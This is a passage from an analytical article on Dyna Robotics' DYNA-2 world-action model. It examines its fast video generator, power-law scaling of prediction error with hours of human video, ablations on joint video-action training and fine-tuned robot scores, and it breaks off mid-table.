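A policy that predicts video first and then chooses actions from it depends heavily on the video predictor. Yu and colleagues raised such a policy's success rate on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated multi-step tasks, from 68.4% to 97.8% by training on robot video and adapting the backbone to predict frames in time order.

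Yuan and colleagues compared three of these approaches within one framework, using RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of more than 50 tasks for two-armed robots. The version that doesn't generate future video at run time succeeded 91.8% of the time, compared with 90.6% for joint generation and 91.3% for video-then-action. Removing video prediction from training lowered the rate to 83.8%. On this benchmark, learning to predict video during training improved the success rate, but generating video at run time did not.

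That supports Dyna's choice, but the models had trained on the same simulated tasks. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* treats the question as unsettled and cites work in which a predicted future made robots more robust to changes in their surroundings. *GlanceWAM* argues that a policy without generated frames lacks an explicit visual target.

Several designs try to keep some of the forecast with less computation. *MoWAM* (2026) doesn't predict future video at run time, but its action part also predicts the path of the robot's gripper or hand. *iWAM* (2026) runs its video model once from noise and passes the internal features to the policy, much like the models that Jang and colleagues studied. Chen compresses video prediction into a single step and uses the result as a visual plan. This method beat the strongest competing system by 18.5 percentage points on real two-armed tasks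 that were new to the model.

Jang and colleagues tested transfer from people to robots, which makes their results especially relevant to DYNA-2. On tasks that appeared in human videos but not in the robot data, their model succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 10.7% for the best competing WAM. Their method improves the forecast features that the policy uses, but it also adds a short history of camera images, so the gain may not come from the forecast alone. Even so, the result suggests that a policy with no forecast may perform worse on unfamiliar tasks.

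### The fast video generator

DYNA-2 can still generate video, and Dyna built a much faster version of this part of the model. According to gmagazine, the original takes about 10.2 seconds to generate a three-second clip from three camera views on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. The fast version takes 0.11 seconds, which is about 27 times faster than real time.

Nearly all of the saving comes from running the network once instead of 100 times, since each of the original's 100 runs takes about 102 milliseconds. According to NVIDIA's description of its own method for the same problem, standard flow-matching generators need many small steps, but developers can train a "student" model to merge several of the "teacher" model's steps into one. This is called *distillation*.

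In the towel example, the original model would miss both corners if it took one large step. The corners are at 3 and −3, and the starting noise is 1. The model can't yet determine which corner is right, so its best first prediction is the average velocity, 1 − 0 = 1. One full step then gives 1 − 1 = 0, the middle of the towel. In video, this kind of averaging produces a blur. Many small steps from the same noise would lead to 3, so the student learns to go there directly.

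Dyna's student model loses some quality. Its clips contain 75% as much motion as real footage, which is less than the teacher's clips contain. They also flicker less than real footage (1.94 against 2.37), which may be another sign that the student smooths out real changes between frames. Its Fréchet video distance, which measures how far generated clips differ statistically from real ones, is 121 (lower is better). No score is reported for the teacher, so it is hard to tell how much distillation worsened this measure.

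gmagazine doesn't mention a use for the generator, and the policy described there has no input for its output. *DreamDojo* gives some idea of the possibilities. Its developers sped up their own video model to 10.81 frames a second and used it for live teleoperation, for evaluating policies and for planning.

Testing a policy with generated video requires predicting what would happen if the robot made a particular movement, so the generator needs that movement as input. A marginal video field takes only the context as input and predicts what is likely to happen next in general, so Dyna would probably have to adapt its generator before using it to test policies.

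### Model size and training compute

Neither Dyna's press release nor gmagazine's summary gives DYNA-2's parameter count or the amount of computing used to train it. Among similar designs, *Fast-WAM* has 6 billion parameters and DreamZero has 14 billion.

Dyna's scaling results are harder to interpret without knowing the model's size and how long it was trained. A small model can run out of capacity as its dataset grows, so if improvement slows, the cause could be the model's size or the limits of human video. If Dyna trained longer on its larger datasets, some of the improvement would come from the extra computing rather than the extra hours of video.

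## How does prediction improve as the hours of human video grow?

DYNA-2's prediction error fell each time Dyna trained on a larger set of human video. Between 1,000 and 1,000,000 hours, the error fell by about 12% on unseen human video and by 35% on robot recordings, even though none of the models had been trained on robot data. Most of that 35% came in one step, from 10,000 to 100,000 hours, so the results are less regular than Dyna's formula suggests.

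### The data ladder

Dyna's four training sets form a *data ladder*, in which each set contains all the smaller ones and has the same mix of sources. If 60% of the million hours came from homes and 40% from workshops (made-up shares), then the 1,000-hour set would have 600 hours from homes and 400 from workshops.

According to gmagazine, this means the difference between two models on the ladder can't come from a change in the type of data. Suppose Dyna had instead trained one model on 10,000 hours from kitchens and a second on 100,000 hours from laundries. The second model would probably predict towel folding better, but nobody could tell whether the extra hours or the switch to laundries had helped.

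Nesting doesn't hold variety constant, though, because a larger sample from the same sources usually includes more people, rooms and tasks, as well as more footage of each. *Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of hours and tasks separately. Its model scored higher on a benchmark's generalization tests after training on 4,000 hours of 500 common tasks than on 12,000 hours of 6,000 tasks (7.8 against 7.0). Hours and variety therefore have separate effects, and Dyna's comparison can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

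Dyna scored every model on the same 100 hours of human video, which overlapped with none of the training sets, so the scores are comparable. gmagazine's summary doesn't specify whether Dyna also kept the people and homes separate. If different clips of the same kitchen appear in the training and test footage, a model could score better because it has trained on that kitchen. A larger training set is more likely to include it, which would make the benefit of extra video look bigger than it is.

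### Did anything else change with the data?

Ideally, the four models would differ only in their training data. The summary on gmagazine doesn't cover whether Dyna held the model size, the number of training steps and the amount of computing constant. No experiment can hold everything else constant, because a model with less data must either train for less time or repeat its data more often.

If each model processes a million hours of video during training, the model with the most video sees each hour once, while the model with the least sees each hour 1,000 times. Both use the same amount of computing, but the model with the least video may *overfit*, meaning it learns accidental details of its training examples and gets worse at predicting new ones. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that language models overfit when developers repeated limited text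 using existing methods. They got better results by tuning weight decay, a setting that discourages overfitting, and the best value was 30 times the standard one. If Dyna used the same settings for all four models, those with less video may have predicted worse than they would have with better settings.

If each model instead went through its own dataset once, the million-hour model would get 1,000 times as much training as the model with the least video. Either way, something other than new video could cause part of the measured improvement.

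*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* reports that power laws also appear in imitation learning and world modelling, but that their coefficients depend heavily on design choices such as the tokenizer, which converts data into tokens. This suggests that Dyna's formulas describe one model and training method, and that another company could get quite different numbers from the same video.

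### The measured errors

In both tests, the model receives recorded images and predicts the movement that followed. The human-video test compares these predictions with pseudo-action labels, which contain tracking errors. The robot test uses recordings of 39 tasks on two stationary platforms with a pair of lightweight YAM robot arms. Twelve of the tasks are Dyna's own, and 27 come from the public dataset xdof ABC.

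The measured errors below come from gmagazine. The fitted values come from putting each number of hours into Dyna's formulas.

| Hours of training video | MSE on human video | Fitted value | MSE on robot recordings | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.180 | 0.187 |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.174 | 0.159 |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 0.135 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 0.114 |

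A model trained only on people needs a way to represent a robot's movement, so Dyna presumably converted the robot recordings into the same format as the human labels, with a wrist position and a grasp signal. Sun and colleagues did something similar. They used the position and orientation of the hand or gripper and how far it was open, and left out the robot's joint angles.

An error of 0.117 is hard to judge because the summary doesn't include the units or a simple baseline, such as the error of a program that always predicts no movement. If that program scored 0.13, then 0.117 would be unimpressive, but if it scored 1.0, the model would have learned a lot about robot movement from watching people. The error is also averaged over 39 tasks, so large improvements on a few of them could account for much of the fall.

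### How to read the power laws

For human video, Dyna fitted the formula

MSE = 0.0691 × *D*^−0.0184,

where *D* is the number of hours of training video. For robot recordings, the formula is

MSE = 0.306 × *D*^−0.0713.

Both are *power laws*, which means that multiplying the data by a given factor always multiplies the error by the same amount, set by the exponent. For robot recordings, ten times as much data multiplies the fitted error by 10^−0.0713, or about 0.85, a 15% reduction. The reduction is the same from 1,000 to 10,000 hours as from 100,000 to 1,000,000, although the second increase requires 100 times as many additional hours.

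Multiplying the error by 0.85 for each tenfold increase gives a 39% reduction over a thousandfold increase, slightly more than the 35% that Dyna measured. For human video, the fitted reduction is only about 4% per tenfold increase and 12% over the thousandfold increase.

The number at the front of each formula is the fitted error at one hour of video. It has little practical meaning, because Dyna's smallest model trained on 1,000 hours.

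With exponents this small, large improvements require far more data. To halve the robot error, Dyna would need about 17,000 times as much video (2^(1/0.0713)). That would take the dataset from a million hours to 17 billion, or about two hours of footage from every person alive. Halving the error on human video would take more than 20 quadrillion times as much data. In practice, any large improvement would require changing the model or the type of data as well as adding footage.

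### What the accuracy measures add

Dyna also reported the mean absolute error, which is the average size of an error without squaring. On human video it fell from 0.140 to 0.127 over the ladder. Two further measures, "accuracy@0.1" and "accuracy@0.5", count how often predictions are close enough to the recorded movement:

| Hours of training video | Human video, accuracy@0.1 | Human video, accuracy@0.5 | Robot recordings, accuracy@0.5 |
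|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 40% | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.1% | 44% | 7.4% |
| 100,000 | 2.4% | 45% | 13.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6% | 47% | 15.9% |

The public summary doesn't define "close enough", but if the thresholds use the same scale as the MSE, the measure must be stricter than the share of individual predicted numbers within 0.1 or 0.5 of the recorded value. The million-hour model's MSE is 0.054. An error of more than 0.5 has a square of more than 0.25, so if 22% of the numbers were that far off, they alone would add more than 0.055 to the MSE. At least 78% of the numbers must therefore be within 0.5, yet the reported accuracy is 47%. Dyna may require every number in an action to be within the threshold at once, or the thresholds may use a different scale.

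gmagazine emphasizes that accuracy@0.1 rose by 51% while MSE improved by 12%, and concludes that more data helps most with precise movement. That comparison is misleading. The 51% is the relative increase from 1.7% to 2.6%, less than one percentage point. Counted as failures, the same change is from 98.3% to 97.4%, a reduction of about 1%.

The robot result is more impressive because accuracy@0.5 more than doubled, but the best model's predictions still missed the looser threshold about 84% of the time.

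### Is the improvement smooth and predictable?

Every measure improved at every step as the amount of human video grew a thousandfold, and it would be surprising if that happened by chance. Dyna Robotics made a stronger claim than these results support. It said that its robots get better "smoothly and predictably" with "every added hour" of video, and that the gains have not levelled off.

The robot error fell by 3% in the first tenfold increase in video, 29% in the next and 6% in the last, which makes "smoothly" harder to defend. About four-fifths of the total reduction came between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. The experiment also provides little evidence about "every added hour", because Dyna tested only four amounts of data.

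The formula has an R² of 0.884 for robot recordings and 0.919 for human video. R² measures how much of the variation in the results a formula accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. High values are easy to get here because the formula has two adjustable numbers and only four points to match in each case. If the error stayed the same from 1,000 to 10,000 hours, dropped once, and then stayed the same from 100,000 to 1,000,000, a power law fitted to those results would still have an R² of 0.80.

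A stricter test of whether the improvement is predictable is to fit a curve to the results from fewer hours of video and forecast the results from more. A power law fitted to only the 1,000-hour and 10,000-hour results predicts a robot error of 0.168 at 100,000 hours, much higher than the 0.124 Dyna measured. Adding the 100,000-hour result to the fit gives a forecast of 0.108 at a million hours, lower than the measured 0.117.

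#### The jump between 10,000 and 100,000 hours

Dyna reported an "inflection" in this range, according to gmagazine. The summary doesn't include an explanation from the company, but several are plausible.

Overfitting is one possible explanation. If Dyna's smaller models were trained on the same footage many times, they may have learned details of particular people and rooms that helped on similar human video but were useless for robots. That would fit with the error on human video, which barely changed over the same step, from 0.057 to 0.056. Alternatively, the model may need to see enough variety in hands, objects and viewpoints before it can separate a movement from the appearance of the person making it.

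The jump could also be partly luck. Training starts from random settings and processes the data in a random order, so two models trained on the same footage will differ somewhat. topicqueue's description suggests that Dyna trained only one model for each amount of data. If so, we can't tell how large this difference usually is. Physical robot scores also rose most between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, so the jump probably isn't a quirk of the prediction test. However, the physical tests started from the same pretrained models, so an unusually good or bad training run would affect both sets of results.

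Dyna could narrow this down by training several models at 10,000 and 100,000 hours, and a few more at perhaps 30,000. These runs would take little compute compared with the million-hour run.

#### One law or two?

gmagazine presents the robot result as the human scaling law transferring to robots. More human video did improve predictions on both, which is an important finding. But the robot exponent is almost four times as large as the human one, and the improvements came at different steps. Error on human video fell most between 1,000 and 10,000 hours, when the robot error hardly moved.

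A developer who used only the human-video results to decide how much more video to collect might have stopped at 10,000 hours, since the next tenfold increase reduced the error on human video by just 2%. The developer would then have missed most of the improvement on robots.

#### Why the formula can't rule out a plateau

Both of Dyna's formulas approach zero error as the amount of data increases, but real prediction error can't reach zero. Two people with the same view of a towel may reach for different corners, and no amount of training will let the model predict from that view which corner a person will choose. The model also can't predict errors in the hand tracking, which add to its prediction error.

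Researchers can allow for this by adding an *error floor*, *E*:

MSE = *E* + *A* × *D*^−α,

where *A* and α have the same roles as the two numbers in Dyna's formulas. The curve flattens as it approaches *E*. Kim and colleagues use the level at which their own fitted curve flattens to estimate the best result a training method could ever reach.

Suppose the MSE floor for human video is 0.050. The removable error would then have fallen by two-thirds, from 0.012 at 1,000 hours to 0.004 at a million, which would make Dyna's progress look much better than the 12% reduction in total MSE does. However, unlimited further video could reduce the MSE only from 0.054 to 0.050.

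The four measured points can't distinguish a curve with a floor from one without. A formula with no floor can't produce a plateau, so a reasonably good fit to it isn't evidence against one. On robot recordings, the small gain from the last tenfold increase in hours of video (6%) could be an early sign of a plateau, but the gain from the first increase was even smaller (3%) and was followed by a large improvement.

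### What would ten million hours do?

Dyna has described a path to 10 million hours of video. If its robot formula held at that scale, the fitted error would fall about 15%, from 0.114 to 0.097. If the next tenfold increase instead helped only as much as the last one, the measured error would fall from 0.117 to about 0.110.

The uncertainty is much wider than those two figures suggest. A standard 95% prediction interval for ten million hours, calculated from the four points, runs from about 0.05 to 0.18. The top of that range is as bad as the 1,000-hour model. More video is unlikely to undo all the progress so far, but four points are too few to predict a fifth precisely.

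It is hard to judge from prediction error alone whether the extra video would be worth its price, because customers pay for folded towels.

### Why a lower error may not make a better robot

The test on recordings is *open-loop*, meaning the model's predictions don't affect what it sees next. If it predicts a bad grasp, the next image still comes from the recording, where the grasp succeeded. A working robot operates in a *closed loop*, so it has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, which may be unlike anything in the recordings.

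MSE can also be lower for the worse policy. Take the towel with corners at 3 and −3 again, with the recordings evenly split between them. A policy that always aims for the middle (0) can't pick up the towel, and its squared error is 9 every time. A policy that picks a corner at random can pick it up, but its squared error is 0 when it matches the recording and 36 when it doesn't, for an average of 18.

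When either of two corners is acceptable, flow matching helps DYNA-2 choose one instead of aiming for the middle, so its MSE may understate how useful its movements are. Accuracy within a set tolerance handles this case better, which is a good reason to report it alongside MSE. With a tolerance of 0.5, a policy that picks a corner is scored as correct half the time, while a policy that aims for the middle is never scored as correct. Both measures still count only one of the corners as correct.

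Another problem is that action error measures only the movement of the hand or gripper. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained world models on video from 14,000 contributors and scored predictions of the hands and the objects separately. In one example, their best model placed the hands almost exactly right, but the sheet of paper being folded had the wrong shape throughout. They concluded that more first-person video brings predictions of the person close to their limit, while predictions of the person's effect on the world remain far behind. A low action error on DYNA-2's tests could hide a similar weakness, although a video model is not the same as a robot policy.

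*EgoScale* (2026) provides the best evidence for this kind of test. It describes a vision-language-action model trained on 20,854 hours of labelled human video, where error on held-out human data correlated strongly with performance on real robots. This suggests that prediction error is useful for comparing models that share a design and training method. It doesn't establish how much a given reduction in error improves robot performance, and two measures that both improve with more data will tend to correlate anyway. DYNA-2's results are also a reason not to rely on error on human data in particular, since it hardly changed over the step where error on robot data fell most.

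Sun and colleagues cite DYNA-2 among several models with promising scaling results, but argue that scaling curves don't fully reveal which features of human video help robots. They therefore tested their own models on physical robots and in simulation. Dyna also seems to think that robot performance is what ultimately matters, since TMTPost's introduction to its interview with Ma describes real deployment as the "only evaluation" of a robot.

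Language model developers often deal with this problem by fitting one curve that predicts error from the scale of training and another that predicts task scores from error. Dyna could do the same with its 39 prediction tasks and its physical tests. The relationship between prediction error and success in the physical tests may be far from linear, because a robot fails to turn a key whether it misses the keyhole by two centimetres or by one.

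## What does predicting video add that predicting actions does not?

Training DYNA-2 to predict video as well as actions made it much better at predicting how a robot moves, but no better at predicting how a person moves. Dyna found this through two ablations, experiments that remove or vary one ingredient and measure the effect. The first removed video prediction from training. The second kept the amount of action-labelled video fixed and added increasing amounts of unlabelled video. Both compared the models' predictions with robot recordings before any training on robots, so they have the same limits as the open-loop scores on the data ladder.

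### Training without video prediction

Dyna trained two models on each of several amounts of action-labelled human video. One learned to denoise video and actions together, as DYNA-2 does, and the other learned actions only. The joint model predicted better on all 39 robot tasks at every amount of data.

Even if both methods were equally good, the chance of a clean sweep would be higher than the 1 in 550 billion expected for 39 independent tasks. The same two models make all the predictions, so one lucky training run could give a model most of the wins. Luck is much less likely to favour the joint model at every data size. The number of wins doesn't show how large they were.

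The action-only models also overfitted badly as their data grew, while the joint models kept improving. More data usually reduces overfitting, because a quirk of one kitchen matters less to a model trained on a thousand. But every hour of Dyna's footage comes from a person, so extra hours can't correct a learned behavior that works only for people.

Several good cues for predicting how a person's hand will move may not carry over to a robot. Someone about to pick up a towel usually looks at it first, which turns the head camera towards the towel before the hand moves. The fingers also begin to open as the hand approaches. A robot on a stationary platform doesn't look before it reaches, and it may have no fingers.

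Such cues could do great harm on a robot while hardly affecting tests on people. As a made-up example, suppose a hand is about to move 4 centimetres. A model can estimate the distance from the towel's position or from the person's posture, and the two estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. On human video, the model's MSE is 1.00 if it uses the towel alone and 0.95 if it averages the two estimates, so training on actions alone favours the average. On a robot, the posture cue is missing. If that estimate comes out as zero, the model predicts about 2 centimetres instead of 4, and its MSE rises to 4.25. A model that used only the towel would still have an MSE of 1.00.

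A model that also predicts video has to represent the towel in detail to predict how it will move. The action layers can then use this information, which is still available when a robot replaces the person. This mechanism would fit Dyna's results, but error scores alone can't confirm which cues the models used.

Yuan and colleagues ran a similar ablation on *Fast-WAM*. Removing the video loss lowered its success rate by eight points on RoboTwin and from 97.6% to 93.5% on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. They trained and tested each model on the same kind of robot, so reliance on human cues can't explain the drop. Video prediction apparently helps even when the robot's body stays the same. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that the real-world evidence for *Fast-WAM*'s approach is still limited.

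### Adding video without action labels

In its other ablation, Dyna kept 50,000 hours of action-labelled human video and added up to 50,000 hours of video only.

| Video-only hours added | MSE on robot recordings | Error on human video, relative to no added video |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.340 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.245 | 101% |
| 10,000 | 0.170 | 103% |
| 50,000 | 0.120 | 104% |

Adding footage with no robots or action labels cut robot error by 65%. The first 1,000 hours of it lengthened the dataset by only 2% but cut the error by 28%.

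The starting error of 0.340 is much higher than the data ladder would suggest. On the ladder, the model with 1,000 hours of human video scored 0.180, and those with 10,000 and 100,000 hours scored 0.174 and 0.124. A jointly trained model with 50,000 labelled hours should have scored between those last two. Most likely, the model with no added video didn't learn to predict video at all, even on its labelled footage. If so, much of the 65% reduction came from introducing video prediction, and only part of it from having more video.

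Dyna repeated the experiment with 250,000 labelled hours and up to 750,000 video-only hours. The error fell 16%, from 0.10 to 0.084. The starting error of 0.10 is lower than the 0.117 of the million-hour model on the ladder. That would be hard to explain if this model had learned only actions and overfitted as Dyna's other action-only models did, so it probably learned to predict video on its labelled footage from the start. The settings must also have differed from the ladder's in some other way, because a quarter of the footage produced a better score.

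The larger run is therefore probably the better guide to what Dyna would gain from buying more unlabelled video. At the Chinese prices for human video discussed earlier, 750,000 hours would cost about $11 million to $32 million. A 16% reduction in error is modest for that money, but it is larger than the 9% that the ladder's formula predicts when total footage quadruples. Unlabelled hours seem to have been at least as useful as ordinary ones, though the starting error is rounded, so the true reduction could be from 12% to 20%.

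In its press release, Dyna Robotics described training on video as a new scaling axis for physical AI. The ablations support treating video as a separate axis, since robot error fell when only the amount of video changed. However, every model in these experiments also trained on at least 50,000 hours of estimated actions.

Ye and colleagues found a similar benefit with far less footage. They gave DreamZero 10 to 20 minutes of video-only demonstrations, from people or from a different robot, and its performance on unseen tasks improved by more than 42% in relative terms. DreamZero had already trained on robot actions, so it only had to learn a new task from the video, whereas DYNA-2's models had to predict the movements of a body they had never controlled.

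### Why the human error matters

Unlabelled video helped DYNA-2 handle the change of body, but its predictions of people got slightly worse at each step. This is more informative than a rise in every score because it suggests that the video did not simply make the model better overall.

According to the robotics company Physical Intelligence, earlier research usually bridged the gap between human and robot bodies by aligning human and robot data by hand. *ZimaBlue* (2026) pretrains a world-action model on 120,000 hours of video and uses a separate training stage to align video and actions across bodies. Dyna's result suggests that video prediction can close part of the gap without such a stage.

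The 4% rise in error on people is small enough to be a side effect of the shared layers, where capacity used to predict how a towel sags isn't available for predicting the angle of a person's wrist. It also fits the made-up example above, where ignoring posture raised the error on people by about 5% and cut the error on the robot by three quarters.

As on the data ladder, a developer who checked only held-out human video would have missed the benefit for robots.

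### Why might video prediction help with a new body?

On this account, predicting video teaches the model about features of objects and contact that are the same whether a human or a robot is acting, such as how a bottle tips over when something pushes it.

Predicting video could act as regularisation. An extra training task can stop a model from specialising too narrowly, even if the content of that task is unimportant. Predicting video could keep the shared layers from specialising in human cues. It could also preserve what the original video generator had learned before Dyna trained it, which may include what robots look like.

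Additional video shows the model more rooms, objects and lighting conditions. The model might do better on robot recordings simply because they look more familiar.

Dyna's experiments are good evidence that exposure to more scenes isn't the whole explanation. The joint models beat the action-only models at every amount of labelled data, apparently without any additional footage. In the experiment with added video, the error fell sharply with the first 1,000 hours, which can't have contained many scenes unlike those in the 50,000 labelled hours. If exposure to more scenes were the whole explanation, footage of more kitchens should also have improved predictions of people in kitchens, but it didn't.

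Extra scenes could still explain some of the later fall from 0.245 to 0.120. But if Dyna sampled its training examples in proportion to hours, video-only examples rose from 2% to half of training over that range. The model would then have had both more varied video and more training in predicting video. Dyna could separate these effects by repeating the same 1,000 hours of video until they made up half of training.

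Shared features and regularisation are harder to tell apart, because under either explanation robot error should fall while human error stays about the same. A useful test would replace video prediction with a task that involves little physics, such as reconstructing the current frame. If robot error fell just as much, regularisation would be the better explanation.

An ablation in *MoWAM* comes fairly close to this test. During training, the full model predicts both future video and the robot's future motion, and it succeeded on 76.0% of attempts. Success fell to 65.7% without the motion target and to 33.1% without video prediction. An arbitrary extra task therefore can't substitute for video, which favours the explanation based on shared features. However, the experiment didn't test transfer from humans to robots, and without the video task, training may also have erased some of the original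 generator's knowledge.

In *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a limit to what video alone can teach. They tested how well a small additional model could recover a robot's action from the internal features of various vision models. Features from models pretrained on video worked best, and accurate pixel reconstruction didn't guarantee good results. But when they trained two of the video models further, the large gains came from pairing each change in the scene with the correct action, not from generic prediction of the next state. This is a good reason for Dyna to keep a substantial amount of labelled footage, even if most new hours have no labels.

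### Can learning actions damage the video model?

The video part of a world-action model can help the action part only if it keeps its own knowledge during training. In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, published in October 2026, Guo and colleagues warn that adding action parts carelessly can substantially weaken a video model's ability to generalise. The paper relies on earlier work for this claim and has no ablation testing it, but its training method is designed to prevent the problem.

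The method starts with a 14-billion-parameter video generator and trains it on clips of people and robots handling objects. Each clip covers a complete step, such as placing a cup on a shelf, and has a detailed caption. A further round of training makes the generator fast enough for a robot. The method adds an action part, with 0.9 billion parameters, only after this video training. Early in action training, the generator's original weights stay frozen and only a small set of added weights changes, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

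On a real two-armed ALOHA robot, this policy succeeded on 58.5% of attempts across ten categories of new tasks, compared with 40.0% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a VLA, and 20.5% for a 14-billion-parameter version of *Fast-WAM*. The large gap between the two world-action models can't be credited to the protective training alone, because the better one also used a predicted future and had much more careful video training. The video training clearly mattered, since the share of the generator's robot videos that followed the instruction fell from 90% to 42% when it learned from fixed-length clips instead of complete steps.

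*ZERITH V2.5* (2026) provides one reason to train the video part first. If video and actions train together from the start, corrections to the video could overwhelm corrections to the actions. Adapting the video model to the target setting before adding actions shrank the training signal from video prediction by 95.2%, while the signal from action prediction shrank by only 4.0%. This made the action signal about 20 times as strong relative to the video signal as it had been.

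The evidence behind the warning in *Video Prediction Policy 2* comes from *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio* (Mishra, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested whether policies could recombine parts of tasks they had learned. For example, a robot that has learned to put cream cheese in a bowl, and to put the bowl on a cabinet, has to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Three policies built on video models succeeded on 97.6% to 98.6% of familiar LIBERO tasks but only 6.4% to 10.5% of recombined ones. π0.5, a VLA, succeeded on 26.8% of the recombined tasks, so a world-action model doesn't automatically generalise better than a VLA.

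Mishra and colleagues then built their own policies, varying how much training could change the video model and whether the policy learned video and actions together. Their best policy, which reached 55.7% on the recombined tasks, learned both together but used LoRA to limit changes to the video model. Joint training of the kind Dyna uses is therefore not harmful in itself.

They also found cases where the video part predicted the right plan but the action part repeated a familiar movement instead of following it. To measure this, they divided the action part's attention to predicted frames by its attention to the current frame, and found that the ratio was higher in successful attempts. Strengthening the influence of the predicted plan and the instruction at the right moments raised success on recombined tasks to 59.4%. On real YAM arms, which Dyna also uses, it raised success from 71.7%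 to 83.3%, with 5 to 15 trials of each task.

DYNA-2's action part doesn't attend to predicted frames, so its ratio is zero by design and it can't follow even a good forecast. *Fast-WAM* has the same design and succeeded on only 9.4% of the recombined tasks. DYNA-2 may have a similar weakness, which prediction error on recordings of whole tasks might not reveal.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?*. Their model sometimes predicts the resulting video from the true actions, and at other times generates the actions itself. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting, layout and camera position, it succeeded 59.3% of the time, compared with 53.4% for a version whose video part, like DYNA-2's, had no access to actions. Learning actions also made the model's video predictions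 more accurate. However, they note that NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 lost a little video quality when it also learned actions, so the outcome seems to depend on how the two parts connect.

### Are the predicted futures good enough to act on?

A world-action model can fail on a new task because it predicts the wrong future, or because it can't work out the movements that would produce the right one. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* and found that failures came mainly from predicting the wrong future.

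They trained an inverse-dynamics model, which infers the robot movement between two images, on 9,637 hours of robot data. They then froze it and gave it images of tasks it hadn't trained on. Some images came from real recordings of successful attempts, and the rest came from two video generators that hadn't trained on those tasks either. In each case, a simulated robot carried out the inferred movements.

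| Source of the movements | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| Recorded actions, replayed directly | 72.3% |
| Inferred from recorded images | 57.0% |
| Inferred from images generated by Cosmos | 0.4% |
| Inferred from images generated by WAN2.2 | 0.3% |

Replaying recorded actions succeeds only 72.3% of the time, so that is a realistic ceiling. Inferring the actions from real images lowered the success rate by about 15 points, and replacing the real images with generated ones eliminated nearly all the rest. Even when given 50 attempts per task, Cosmos succeeded at least once on only 5.9% of tasks.

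The generated videos often looked plausible overall but got the important details wrong. Both generators used much of their capacity on the background, while the gripper looked flat or had impossible fingers. A perfectly rendered wall doesn't help a robot pick up a towel if the gripper closes a centimetre above the cloth.

Zhao and colleagues corrected this with an additional training loss. It passes each generated image through the frozen inverse-dynamics model and penalises the generator when the inferred movement is wrong. A misplaced gripper changes that movement far more than an error in the wallpaper does. With this loss, success rose to 47.0% for WAN2.2 and 51.7% for Cosmos. The comparison used the same inverse-dynamics model for both training and evaluation, which may inflate the result.

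These findings are compatible with Dyna's. Zhao and colleagues executed the motions shown in fully generated videos, whereas DYNA-2 uses only the features that video prediction helps to form, which can be useful even if the generated gripper is wrong. But the findings suggest that ordinary video prediction is an inefficient way to learn such features. Adding the new loss to *Fast-WAM*, which generates no video when it acts, raised its success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 51.5% to 55.9%. Dyna might get a similar improvement by penalising errors in the predicted hands and objects more heavily than those in the background. To do this with human video, Dyna would need a model that infers hand movements from generated frames. It could train that model on the pseudo-action labels it already has.

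## How well do real robots perform after fine-tuning?

After fine-tuning, Dyna's models performed better on physical robots when pretrained on more human video. Dyna post-trained its four models on 14 tasks, and the average score rose from 20% with 1,000 hours of human video to 53% with a million hours, as topicqueue reported. That increase is too large to be explained by chance in the trials. But most of the gain from the last tenfold increase in video came from a single task, turning a key in a lockbox.

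### The robots and the tasks

Dyna used three kinds of robot, according to the public summary of its technical report. The first is a pair of YAM arms, each with six joints and a two-jaw parallel gripper. The second has the same arms but with five-fingered WUJI-2 hands, which have 20 joints each. The third is a prototype with a roughly human-like upper body.

The tasks include clearing a trash tray, packing a first-aid kit, putting together a tote, scooping food, tying a rope, preparing hangers, fetching a particular drink from a fridge, turning the lockbox key and unscrewing a bottle cap. These are closer to paid work than stacking blocks, a common laboratory task, although there is probably little commercial demand for robots that open lockboxes.

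For fine-tuning, Dyna used at most 10 hours of robot data per task, or at most 140 hours in total, and no human video. By contrast, *EgoScale* adds a training stage between pretraining and post-training that pairs human and robot data, according to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), an open recipe for training robot models on both kinds of experience. Dyna's experiment is easier to interpret without that stage, because any benefit from the human video had to come through pretraining.

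The ladder has no model with zero hours of human video, which Dyna could have made by post-training its video generator directly on robot data. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 20% at the bottom of the ladder came from human video and how much from the generator or the robot demonstrations.

### What a score of 53% means

Dyna's averages are "normalized" scores, a term the public summary doesn't define. Robotics researchers often give points for completing parts of a task, then divide by the maximum so that every task counts equally. For example, a robot might get one point for opening the fridge, one for grasping the right drink and one for taking it out. A robot that opens the fridge and grasps the right drink but drops it before taking it out would score 67% without completing the task.

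If Dyna gave partial credit like this, the robots could have averaged 53% while completing far fewer than 53% of their attempts.

The number of trials isn't public either, but every published result for the lockbox and the bottle cap is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten attempts per model. The drink scores (58%, 75% and 83%) match 7, 9 and 10 out of 12, which could mean 12 attempts marked pass or fail, or four attempts worth up to three points each.

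### The scores up the ladder

Only three of the 14 tasks have public scores for all four models. If the overall average gives each task equal weight, we can work out the average for the other 11 by subtraction. For example, the scores of the model pretrained on a million hours add up to 14 × 53 = 742. Subtracting its scores on the three tasks (90, 50 and 83) leaves 519, an average of about 47 for the other 11.

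| Hours of human video | All 14 tasks | Lockbox key | Bottle cap | Drink from fridge | Other 11 tasks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 58% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 0% | 10% | 75% | 28% |
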